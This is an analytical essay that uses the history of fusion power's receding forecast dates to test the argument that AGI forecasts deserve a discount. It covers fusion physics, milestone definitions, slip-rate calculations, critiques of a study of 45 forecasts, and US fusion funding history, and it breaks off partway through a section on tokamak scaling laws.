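# Fusion power's receding arrival date as a comparison for AGI forecasts

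## What "thirty years away" means for fusion and for AGI

Nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Physicists have worked since the 1950s to generate electricity from it, and for most of that time they have expected to succeed within a few decades. No fusion plant has yet sold electricity. The delay is a standing joke both inside and outside the field. The textbook *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (Xie, 2024) opens with the remark that fusion has always been "thirty years away". In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan accepts the description and blames years of low funding.

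Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Heads of the major AI companies have said they expect it within a few years, and some sceptics reply by comparing it to fusion. Chambers (2026) says in one sentence of *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away* that AGI will be like fusion, always five to ten years off. That claim has to be tested carefully because neither "fusion" nor "AGI" refers to a single event.

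### How fusion works

Most designs for a fusion power plant would burn two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, because that pair fuses most easily. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse into a helium nucleus and a free neutron, releasing 17.6 million electronvolts. The helium nucleus carries 3.5 million of that, and because it is electrically charged, it can stay in the fuel and help keep it hot. The neutron carries the other 14.1 million and, having no charge, flies straight out. A power plant would have to catch the neutrons in a surrounding blanket, use the heat to run steam turbines, and use the neutrons to make tritium from lithium.

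Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse in useful numbers only when the fuel is extremely hot. Even with perfect insulation, deuterium-tritium fuel must reach about 50 million degrees Celsius to keep itself hot, according to *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021). Magnetic fusion machines are designed for two to four times that temperature. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and contact with a solid wall would cool it.

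Researchers have two main ways around this. In magnetic confinement, strong magnetic fields hold a thin plasma away from the walls for a relatively long time while external heaters keep it hot. In laser confinement, which physicists call inertial confinement, a very short burst of laser energy crushes a fuel pellet to enormous density. The fuel's own inertia then holds it together for well under a billionth of a second, during which it burns. Researchers can compare the two approaches using the triple product, which multiplies density, temperature and confinement time.

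### From scientific gain to a commercial plant

A forecast that "fusion" will arrive by some year could refer to any of four achievements, each much harder than the one before.

The lowest milestone is a scientific gain above 1. Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel or, in a laser experiment, to the small target that holds the fuel. It measures how well the physics works and excludes the electricity used to run the heaters or lasers. The next milestone is based on plant gain, the electricity a whole plant produces divided by the electricity it consumes. At a plant gain of 1, the plant produces just enough electricity to run itself. The third milestone is a demonstration plant, which sends fusion electricity to a grid but doesn't have to make money. The highest is a commercial plant, which sells electricity at a price that covers its costs.

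Wurzel and Hsu's energy balance connects the first two:

plant gain = heating efficiency × generating efficiency × (scientific gain + 1)

Heating efficiency is the share of the electricity consumed that reaches the fuel or target. Generating efficiency is the share of the outgoing heat that the turbines convert into electricity, about 0.4 for an ordinary steam cycle. The "+ 1" appears because the energy spent on heating comes out again as heat, and the turbines can use it. (Wurzel and Hsu themselves work with "engineering gain", which is plant gain minus 1.)

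Wurzel and Hsu use a typical heating efficiency of 0.7 for magnetic machines and 0.1 for lasers. At those efficiencies, a magnetic plant breaks even on electricity at a scientific gain of about 2.6, and a laser plant at 24. A power station has to export electricity as well as break even, and they estimate that practical plants will need a scientific gain of around 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers, or a plant gain of roughly 4 to 6.

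The best-known fusion result of recent years shows how far apart the first two achievements are. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, became the first machine to take a controlled fusion reaction past a scientific gain of 1. According to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022), 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light reached the target and the fuel released about 3.15 MJ. To fire the laser, the facility drew about 300 MJ from the grid. The two ratios are:

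- fusion energy over laser energy: 3.15 / 2.05 ≈ 1.54
- fusion energy over grid electricity: 3.15 / 300 ≈ 0.01

The grid figure is approximate, and laboratory staff have given different values. Officials used 300 MJ at the public briefing, according to Rev's (2022) transcript. Kritcher (2023), who led the design of the shot, gave more than 300 to 400 MJ in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*. Osolin (2024), in *LLNL's Breakthrough Ignition Experiment Highlighted in Physical Review Letters*, quotes the research team as saying that the facility typically consumes 100 times the laser energy, which would be about 205 MJ. Across that range, the second ratio stays between 0.8% and 1.5%, so "about one per cent" is safe.

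Even 1% overstates the shot's value as a source of power, because NIF has no turbines and the 3.15 MJ was heat and fast neutrons. With an ordinary steam cycle attached, the shot would have yielded about 2 MJ of electricity, for a plant gain of 0.007. But NIF was built mainly for research for the US nuclear weapons stockpile, not for efficiency, and less than 1% of the electricity it draws reaches the target as light. Later shots have done better, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports a record of 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy on 7 April 2025, a scientific gain of 4.13. With a laser of 10% efficiency, which Wurzel and Hsu think a power plant could expect, that result would give a plant gain of about 0.2, so the plant would still consume about five times the electricity it made.

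Besides achieving energy gain, a laser plant would have to mass-produce its fuel capsules, fire continually and breed its own tritium. Wurzel and Hsu treat cost and public acceptance as being as important as energy gain, and note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with weaker results so far because they expect them to be cheaper or easier to accept. At the press conference on the 2022 shot, as Buildings reported, the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, said that "a few decades of research" could put it in a position to build a power plant. A forecast of 2022 would therefore have been exactly right for fusion's most famous milestone but badly wrong for a power plant, which was still decades away.

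### What an AGI forecast is a forecast of

This ambiguity is worse in AGI forecasts, because forecasters do not even agree on the list of milestones. OpenAI's founding definition of AGI is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites this definition and also a reported agreement under which OpenAI and Microsoft would count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a description that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises for leaving out physical tasks. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills,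 regardless of what it can already do.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make the target measurable. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Models have improved a good deal since then. A system could reach 100% without displacing a single worker, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. In fusion terms, their AGI is closer to scientific gain, a laboratory result, while the $100 billion test is closer to a commercial plant.

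The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When respondents were asked instead about full automation of labour, the even-odds year was 2116. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites these dates in arguing that the dispute over AGI is not only about evidence. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems already are AGI, because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic one could not be applied without data on jobs. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the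 exact tally deserves little weight. Still, two people can agree on everything a system does and disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

An AGI forecast therefore means little without a definition of AGI. The same is true of a claim that an AGI date has slipped, since a forecaster can move the date later because progress was slow or because they now define AGI as something harder to achieve.

### Horizon and slip rate

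Two numbers describe a receding date. The horizon is the number of years between a forecast and the arrival date it names. The slip rate is the number of years the arrival date moves later for each calendar year that passes:

slip rate = (new arrival date − old arrival date) / (years between the two forecasts)

Suppose an expert in 1980 forecasts fusion power for 2010, and in 2000 the same expert forecasts it for 2030. Both forecasts put fusion 30 years away. The forecast date moved 20 years in 20 years, so the slip rate is 1. This is what "always thirty years away" means, and if it continued forever, fusion would never arrive.

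A slip rate of 0 means that the project is on schedule, and a negative rate means that the forecast date is moving earlier. A rate between 0 and 1 means that the date is moving later, but slowly enough that the goal is still getting nearer. If the expert had said 2020 in the second forecast, the slip rate would have been 0.5, and the horizon would have shrunk to 20 years, or by half a year per year. If a slip rate *s* holds steady, the true wait is the stated horizon divided by (1 − *s*). At a steady rate of 0.5, the 30 years forecast in 1980 would become 60. A field can therefore miss its dates repeatedly and still reach its goal, so the sceptic's case depends on how close to 1 the slip rate has been.

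The calculation also assumes that both forecasts are about the same event. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares two of Musk's predictions. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus treats this as one prediction with the date quietly pushed back, which gives a slip of two years over about 2.4 years, or a rate of roughly 0.8. But doing everything digital at a superhuman level is arguably harder than being smarter than any one person, in which case the harder target accounts for some of the two-year slip.

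### The argument from fusion

Sceptics usually offer the comparison as a quip. Written out as an argument, it has three steps:

1. Fusion insiders repeatedly named near dates for fusion power, and they were wrong.
2. AGI insiders resemble them in their incentives and their optimism.
3. So the dates that AGI insiders name deserve a discount.

The argument concerns how much to trust a particular group of forecasters. It treats fusion as a reference class, a past case similar enough to AGI to supply a starting estimate. It does not imply that AGI is impossible or even far off. The sections below test each step of the argument.

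Fusion researchers can answer the first step by pointing to funding. Paz-Soldan's complaint implies that the forecast dates depended on government funding that governments did not provide. If so, the researchers may have misjudged budgets more than physics.

The second step has some obvious support. AI companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and Aguilera Briones observes that OpenAI still does so while its chief executive questions whether the term is useful. One commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects technology executives of updating their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same distance away. The commenter cites Musk, who predicted nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that self-driving cars were about a year away. That is a slip rate of about 1, though it comes from one man's predictions about a different technology.

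The third step leaves the size of the discount unspecified, and recent evidence suggests that it could be modest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected too little. Mostly, only company leaders had expected too much, and Todd found that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. At worst, then, their predicted waits needed to be tripled, which is the correction for a steady slip rate of two-thirds. However, Todd tested short-range predictions of AI capabilities, and a forecaster can be nearly right about the next year and a half and still be very wrong about the date of AGI.

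## What fusion forecasts have said since the 1950s

The best-known early forecast came from Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. He predicted that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2008). Read literally, this is a forecast about controlled fusion, not power stations. Time's *Science: The Atomic Future* (1955) reported a stronger prediction, that fusion would produce useful electricity by 1975. Some scientists thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was speaking conservatively.

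When the conference met again in 1958, Bhabha stuck by 1975, as Time's *Science: Monster Conference* (1958) reported. Asked at a press meeting how much longer the work would take, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems, although three years had passed since his original forecast. His slip rate was therefore close to zero, but he was still wrong by at least half a century. A slip rate measures only whether a date recedes, so a forecaster who never revises a wrong date can still score perfectly on it.

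Other speakers in 1958 were more careful. John Cockcroft, a leader of British atomic research, thought that reaching break-even might well take ten years, and that finding out whether an economic fusion power station was practicable would take at least another ten. Edward Teller, the American hydrogen-bomb physicist, correctly told Time that success would not come "before the end of the 20th century". The foreword to the IAEA's booklet credits him with the opposite prediction, that fusion power would be possible before the century ended. Time's account is more reliable because the magazine was reporting from the conference itself. Over fifty years, one of the few correct forecasts had come to be remembered as an optimistic one, which is a reason to be wary of lists of failed predictions compiled from memory.

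In February 1968, David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, told Science News that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years. He thought fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, or between 1993 and 2003 if development took the full five years to begin. Temming revisited the forecast in 2018 in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, and wrote that optimists expected the first plants on the grid no sooner than 2040. Measured from the middle of Rose's range, the date had moved 42 years in 50, a slip rate of 0.84.

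### Official dates since the 1980s

Official forecasts came with conditions. A 1976 US government plan made the arrival date depend on the annual budget, and the *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) tied the schedule to uncertainties about the wider energy supply that could last for several decades. Committees still named years. The *Summary of the Report of the Senior Committee* (Holdren, Berwald and colleagues, 1987), from a committee chaired by John Holdren, suggested a working demonstration plant, "say, by 2010", and the committee's main report followed in 1989. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990), written for the US Secretary of Energy, set later target dates. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collects quotations that include more recent official dates.

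| Year | Forecaster | Target | Date named | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Holdren's committee, US | Demonstration plant | 2010 | 23 |
| 1987 | Holdren's committee, US | Large-scale commercial use | 2015 at the earliest, more probably 2030 or later | 28 to 43 or more |
| 1990 | Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, US | Demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 |
| 1990 | Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, US | Commercial plant | 2040 | 50 |
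| 2012 | European fusion roadmap | Demonstration plant | 2050 | 38 |
| 2019 | European fusion roadmap | Demonstration plant | 2050s | 31 or more |
| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant | 2040 | 19 |
| 2022 | UK government's STEP project | Demonstration plant | 2040 | 18 |

The two American committees reported only three years apart but differed by 15 years on the date of the demonstration plant. They had different members and made different assumptions, so the gap isn't a slip in the ordinary sense, but it greatly affects any measurement of slip. Between 1990 and 2021 the official American date moved from 2025 to 2040, a slip of 0.48 years per calendar year. Starting from Holdren's committee instead gives a rate of 0.88. Both figures may be too low, because the 2021 date is for a pilot plant, which is arguably an easier target than the demonstration plants of the earlier reports.

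Both committees made conditional forecasts. The 1990 plan needed an immediate increase in funding. Holdren's committee assumed that the US, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union would together keep spending at least $1.5 billion a year, in 1985 dollars. It also counted 20 years from a proof of scientific feasibility, which it expected within a few years. The proof required a magnetic machine to reach the temperature and confinement needed for a scientific gain of 1. No magnetic machine has yet achieved the gain itself. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, put the record at 0.63, which the European machine JET set in 1997.

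Tracking forecasts for a single machine avoids some of these comparison problems. ITER, a large international experiment under construction in France, is meant to release more fusion energy than it takes to heat the fuel. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) cites a 1997 source that predicted ITER would be running no later than 2010. By 2018, as Temming reported, the plan was to switch it on in 2025. The date had slipped by about 0.7 years per calendar year, although engineers redesigned ITER in the meantime.

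### Where the joke came from

Nobody has found who first said that fusion is always thirty years away. In May 2026, Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* reported a failed search for the origin, which turned up one researcher's recollection from the 1960s of fusion being 50 years off. The earliest printed version in Takeda and colleagues' collection comes from a 1986 panel discussion at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a speaker said that commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away". Physicists were therefore complaining about the pattern before some of the official dates above were published.

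Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, traces the structure of the joke in his title to an older quip that Brazil is the country of the future "and always will be". His earliest fusion example is from BusinessWeek in 1990, where the physicist Robert Park recites the joke and adds, "Except now, it seems to be 60 years away."

Park had noticed that the number of years in the joke changes, which the standard version leaves out. In the papers that Takeda and colleagues collected, the joke puts fusion 25 or 30 years away in 1986, 50 years away in five sources from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 again in 2018. Journalists have been less consistent. *Forever 20 years away* (Brooks, 2014) uses 20, and Gizmodo's headline uses 10. The number in the research papers roughly followed the serious forecasts of the time, rising in the 1990s and falling in the 2010s.

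### Forty-five sources from 1985 to 2022

Takeda and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test the joke. They searched three academic databases for fusion papers containing phrases such as "years away", followed up references, and kept 45 sources. They gave priority to journal articles but also accepted government reports, editorials and magazine pieces. From each source they took the number of years until fusion, using the midpoint of any range. They labelled each number as referring to a demonstration plant or a commercial plant, judging from context where the source did not say. Some sources gave a figure for both, and the table has 23 forecasts for demonstration power and 26 for commercial power.

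They first fitted a straight line to each group, with the horizon plotted against the year of publication. The slopes were −0.25 for demonstration and −0.43 for commercial plants, so the average horizon shrank by about 2.5 years and 4.3 years per decade. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two slopes. The sentence after it and the table of results have them the right way round.) An arrival date is the publication year plus the horizon, which gives:

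slip rate = 1 + slope of the horizon

With each passing year, the forecast date slipped by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 years for demonstration and 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 years for commercial plants. On these trend lines, fusion was getting closer, but slowly. The demonstration line stands at 21 years in 2022 and falls by a quarter of a year annually, so it would reach zero around 2105. The commercial line starts higher but falls faster, and would reach zero around 2100.

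Those years are unsuitable as predictions because they would have companies selling fusion electricity at a profit five years before the first demonstration plant. The slopes are also uncertain. If there were no trend, scatter alone would produce a demonstration slope at least this far from zero about one time in five (p = 0.21), and a commercial slope about one time in six (p = 0.17). The 95% confidence interval for the slip rate runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.15 for demonstration plants and from about 0 to 1.2 for commercial plants. The data are therefore compatible both with a commercial date that stayed fixed and with one that receded by more than a year per calendar year.

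Takeda and colleagues prefer curved fits, which let the horizon grow and then shrink. Extra terms can never make a fit worse, but here they helped a good deal. The share of the variation explained rose from 7% to 34% for demonstration and from 8% to 45% for commercial plants, and both curves are statistically significant. On the curves, pessimism peaked in 2006 for demonstration, at 29 years, and in 2001 for commercial plants, at 53 years. The paper's headline numbers are points on the demonstration curve, not averages of what scientists said in those years:

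| Year | Horizon on the curve | Implied date | Slip rate over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 0 |

The paper concludes that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking". That holds for the last decade in the table, when the forecast date did not move, but it is a strange conclusion to draw from the whole thirty years, in which the horizon shrank by a year and a half and the date moved by 28.5 years. The slip rate over the full period is 0.95, where 1 would mean the horizon had not shrunk at all, and a real series is unlikely to get much closer to 1.

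### How well the study holds up

Only one of the demonstration figures behind that curve dates from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 Lawrence Livermore paper with the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests that this may describe an old hope rather than a current forecast. Without that source, the straight-line slope steepens from −0.25 to −0.57, the slip rate falls from 0.75 to 0.43, and the trend becomes statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). Whether the study finds a trend in the demonstration dates therefore depends on one quotation out of 23. That quotation also accounts for most of the apparent optimism of the early 1990s. For 1990, the curve puts a demonstration plant about 16 years away, while the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, which is missing from the collection, was planning on 35.

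The study also includes no forecasts from before 1985, and its slip rate changes depending on which early forecasts are added. Adding Bhabha's 20 years and Rose's 30 to the demonstration figures raises the rate from 0.75 to 0.92. Also adding Teller's guess, counted as 42 years, lowers it to 0.84.

Takeda and colleagues deliberately counted quotations of the joke that fusion is "always 50 years away" as forecasts, reasoning that an author who repeats it probably agrees with the number. Some authors plainly don't, including one who mentions the phrase "to dispel the notion". About 13 of the 45 sources only repeat the joke, and they supply 11 of the 26 commercial figures. Refitting without those 11 gives a commercial slope of −0.60 instead of −0.43, still not significant (p ≈ 0.23). So the jokes probably made progress look slower than the serious forecasts alone would.

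Several of the other numbers are doubtful too. The table lists "at least 25 years away" as exactly 25. It counts a 2020 report that ITER might achieve a burning plasma in 2035 as a forecast of a demonstration plant, although ITER will generate no electricity. It also counts a 2021 article about companies promising commercial reactors in the 2030s as a demonstration forecast, at 19 years. One book appears twice, in its 2005 and 2012 editions, and both say that a plant could be putting electricity into the grid "within 30 years", which gives a slip rate of exactly 1 between them.

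Searching for numbers of years also misses people who think fusion power will never arrive, so the collection leans towards those who expect it to work. Dittmar's paper *The Future of Nuclear Energy*, first circulated in 2009, for example, concluded that commercial fusion power "will never become a reality".

For commercial plants, averages of the published figures are more informative than either fit. The four figures from 1986 to 1992 average 34 years, which points to arrival around 2023. The nine from 1996 to 2006 average 52 years (around 2055), the five from 2009 to 2015 average 48 (around 2060), and the eight from 2016 to 2022 average 25 (around 2044). Leaving out the jokes barely changes the pattern (36, 53, 60 and 22 years), although the third average then rests on a single source. The expected date moved back by much more than a year per year during the 1990s, then more slowly, and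 then moved earlier. The plasma physicist Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls the predicted wait growing as the programme aged, which fits the middle of this record but not its end.

Some of the recent improvement reflects a change in who was making the forecasts. Private companies' forecasts first appear in the collection in 2021 and 2022, and their predicted waits for fusion power are among the shortest.

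### The same data with the opposite conclusion

Rafelski and Steinmetz plotted forecasts from 1986 to 2025, with the year of each forecast on the horizontal axis and the predicted arrival date on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the present, where the two dates are equal, so fusion arrives when the trend of the forecasts meets that line. They fitted straight lines to the predicted demonstration and commercial dates and concluded that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor "would not become available in the foreseeable future".

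This does not independently confirm the joke, because Rafelski and Steinmetz took their points from three earlier publications, including Takeda and colleagues' paper. The other two are a 2024 review of fusion's readiness and a 2025 paper on ITER's new schedule. Both collections begin in 1986, so much of the data is probably the same. The disagreement comes mainly from the shape of the fit. A straight line through Takeda and colleagues' figures does not reach the diagonal until about 2100, while a curve gives the last ten years more weight than the previous twenty.

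Both sides also have something at stake. Takeda co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, which develops engineering for fusion plants. Rafelski holds patents on rival approaches to fusion, and the paper argues that magnetic machines have no future in civilian energy. Rafelski and Steinmetz would still be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were operating before 2039. That is at most 13 years away, a shorter horizon than most of those they plotted.

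### Whether fusion was always thirty years away

"Always twenty to thirty-five years away" is a fair summary of most forecasts for a demonstration plant. Bhabha gave 20 years in Time's version, Rose gave 25 to 35, and the two American committees gave 23 and 35. The forecasts collected by Takeda and colleagues average 28.5 years for 2000 to 2006 and 20 for 2016 to 2022. The forecast date moved from Bhabha's 1975 to the 2040 on Takeda and colleagues' curve, which is 65 years in 67, a slip rate of 0.97. The evidence is strong for the first step of the sceptic's argument, that insiders named dates and were wrong. The years 1975, 2003, 2010 and 2025 have all passed without a demonstration plant.

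In the late 1980s and again around 2020, researchers expected a commercial fusion plant in roughly thirty years, as the joke has it. For much of the time in between, they were more pessimistic than the joke and said fifty. Some fifty years after Bhabha's speech, Modern Power Systems reported that Chris Llewellyn Smith, who chaired ITER's council, expected it to take "considerably more than thirty years" before fusion could spread on a large scale.

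The best evidence that fusion's arrival date does not always recede is that demonstration forecasts have pointed to about 2040 since roughly 2012. A project on schedule would keep the same date for a decade, but Bhabha's predicted date also stayed the same, and 2040 has not yet arrived. The date may already be moving later. Takeda told Gizmodo in 2026 that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away, the same figure as in the 2023 paper. Taken at face value, that moves the date from 2040 to 2044.

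## Why the fusion dates slipped

Fusion's dates slipped both because funding fell short and because the physics or the engineering proved harder than expected, mostly at different times. Fusion researchers often blame the funding. Misses caused by a lack of money are weak evidence about how well experts judge their own technology, while misses caused by technical difficulty give sceptics a better reason to discount AGI insiders' forecasts.

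### The 1976 plan and what Congress paid

People who blame the delays on underfunding usually cite the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The agency, which then ran federal energy research, described five levels of funding, each with its own forecast of when a demonstration plant would arrive, and left the choice to the White House and Congress.

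| Funding level | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners wrote that at the lowest funding level, "a practical fusion power system might never be built". Later retellings are blunter. Slashdot's *Can Nuclear Fusion Put the Brakes on Climate Change?*, which reposts part of a New Yorker article, labels the outcome at that level "Fusion Never" and puts its funding at about a billion dollars a year in today's money.

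The moderate fusion programme would have cost less per year than the aggressive one but more in total, because the laboratories would have had to keep running for seven more years.

Congress's funding roughly matched the moderate programme at first, then fell far below it. The actual figures below come from the budget table *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, converted to 1978 dollars with the table's price index. Like the 1976 plan, they cover magnetic fusion.

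| Fiscal year | Moderate plan, $ million | Aggressive plan, $ million | Actual budget, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 328 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 229 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1994 | 689 | 1,030 | 156 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 105 |

From 1978 to 1982 the programme received 93% of the funding the moderate plan called for. Over the whole period to 1998 it received about $4.6 billion, which is 42% of what the moderate plan called for and 30% of what the aggressive one did.

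*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the politics behind the delays. In October 1980 President Carter signed an act calling for a $20 billion, 20-year effort to build a demonstration plant by about the end of the century. The energy crisis was ending, Ronald Reagan took office three months later, and the government never carried out the act. In 1990 the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee asked for the annual budget to rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. It warned that without the first instalments fusion would remain a research effort "without reasonably-timed energy objectives".

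For 1996, Congress appropriated 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested and told the department to expect level budgets at best, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. The department's advisers then drew up a restructured programme with no target date for a demonstration plant. Dean is not a neutral source, because he chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, but the budget table supports his account of the cuts.

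The defence is that fusion's arrival depended on how much was spent, not on how many years passed. Paz-Soldan says governments funded it at a "sub-critical level", and the programme stagnated for twenty years because nobody was investing enough to solve all the problems. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the aggressive plan's $15.5 billion had been a fixed price, the United States would have paid it off in 47 years at the 1978 rate of spending, in 2025. By 1998 it had paid $4.6 billion, but the annual budget had shrunk so much that the remaining $10.9 billion would have taken another 104 years. Funding alone would have pushed the date back by 77 years between 1978 and 1998, much more than the real forecasts slipped.

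The real forecasts held up better partly because the United States was not working alone. The 1976 planners put its share of the world effort at about a third. By the early 1980s worldwide spending had reached nearly $1.3 billion a year, according to the Institute for Progress' *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024). In 1978 dollars that is about $950 million, more than the aggressive plan called for in 1982. The world therefore spent enough for an aggressive programme for a few years, but the United States, Europe and Japan each spent heavily on a large machine of the same general type instead of building the sequence of different machines in the plan.

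### Whether full funding would have been enough

The 1998 date depended on physics as well as money. The Energy Research and Development Administration's pessimistic case put a demonstration plant in 2005 under the aggressive budget. If the results available by 1979 were poor, the planners intended to reassess three years later, and they gave no date for that case.

The forecasters were also extrapolating a long way. Electrons in the plasmas of 1976 typically reached 10 to 20 million degrees, but a reactor needed more than 100 million. The beams that heated those plasmas delivered about 0.3 megawatts, while a reactor might need 100.

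The planners' cost estimates look too low as well. They allowed $400 million, roughly $1.6 billion at today's prices, for the ignition test reactor that was to follow the machines then under construction. ITER, its nearest real counterpart, is a more ambitious machine, but it will cost more than ten times as much in real terms. Even if fully funded, the 1976 budget would probably have run out well before the demonstration plant was ready.

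Fusion dates slipped even in the 1970s, when funding was growing quickly. GAO's *Fusion* (1979), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, found that federal spending on fusion over the previous six years was nearly one and a half times the total for the 23 years before that. In 1975 officials expected magnetic fusion to reach a scientific gain of 1 by the late 1970s, and four years later they expected it in the mid-1980s. Over the same four years, the date for laser fusion moved from 1978 to between 1984 and 1988, a slip of 1.5 to 2.5 years for each year that passed. New money takes years to turn into working machines, so the funding increase had not yet had its full effect, but officials knew how much money they had when they made these forecasts.

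Even then, near the peak of funding, they did not expect fusion to supply significant amounts of commercial energy until sometime between 2025 and 2050. A demonstration plant in 1998 would have come at least 27 years before that.

Three large tokamaks of the 1980s provide a cleaner test, because governments paid for them and engineers finished building them. Tokamaks are doughnut-shaped machines that hold the plasma with external magnets and a current running through the plasma. The 1976 plan had the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton starting in mid-1981, and it produced its first plasma in 1982. JET in Europe followed six months later and JT-60 in Japan in 1985. The construction delays were modest, but the machines still fell short of their main goal. GAO recorded that officials expected TFTR to reach a scientific gain of 1. Dean writes that all three machines achieved conditions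 "approximating" it, but none reached it.

The National Ignition Facility had steadier funding because the weapons programme paid for it, but it still missed its target date. It cost $3.5 billion to build, according to Scientific American's *Why Nuclear Fusion Won’t Solve the Climate Crisis*. In constant dollars, the American laser fusion budget more than doubled between 1995 and 1998, while the magnetic fusion budget fell by over a third. In 2004 Dean reported that the plan was to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. Ignition took until December 2022, eighteen years after his report rather than the predicted six.

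### Instability and heat loss

The earliest forecasters were misled by their own reference class, other nuclear projects that had succeeded quickly. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and had a working reactor four years later. The hydrogen bomb took less than three years to develop. Lyman Spitzer, who founded Princeton's fusion programme in 1951, planned to find out within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, a third machine, the Model C, would reach 100 million degrees within a decade and serve as a prototype power reactor.

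Spitzer's design assumed that the particles in a plasma behave independently. Each charged particle would spiral along a magnetic field line and leak out only slowly. But moving particles create electric and magnetic fields that push other particles about, and a small bulge in the plasma can grow until the whole column hits the wall. These runaway distortions are called instabilities. Smaller eddies, or turbulence, carry heat outwards even when the plasma as a whole stays in place.

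The first Princeton machine reached about half its intended temperature and lost its plasma much faster than predicted. The Institute for Progress recounts that researchers kept finding new instabilities and that hotter plasma seemed to escape faster. The Model C later reached one million degrees, a hundredth of the target, and held its plasma for about a thousandth of a second. Funding was not the obstacle in the early years, when the annual American budget rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to $29 million in 1958. Funding stagnated in the 1960s after the disappointing results, and GAO describes interest waning because researchers could not confine the plasma. The physics problems therefore caused some of the shortage of money.

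Progress resumed in 1968, when Soviet researchers announced tokamak plasmas at 10 million degrees with confinement times of up to 20 thousandths of a second. British scientists confirmed the results the next year with a laser thermometer. Nobody really knew why tokamaks worked so well. Researchers built many of them, measured how performance changed with size, shape and magnetic field, and used the resulting scaling laws to design the next ones.

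The scaling laws favoured large machines. Heat leaks out of a plasma by something like a random walk, in which covering twice the distance takes about four times as long. Doubling a tokamak's radius might therefore make confinement four times longer. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* gives a rule for plasma pressure multiplied by confinement time, which is the triple product in other units:

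pressure × confinement time ∝ (shape factor)³ × (magnetic field)⁴ × (radius)³

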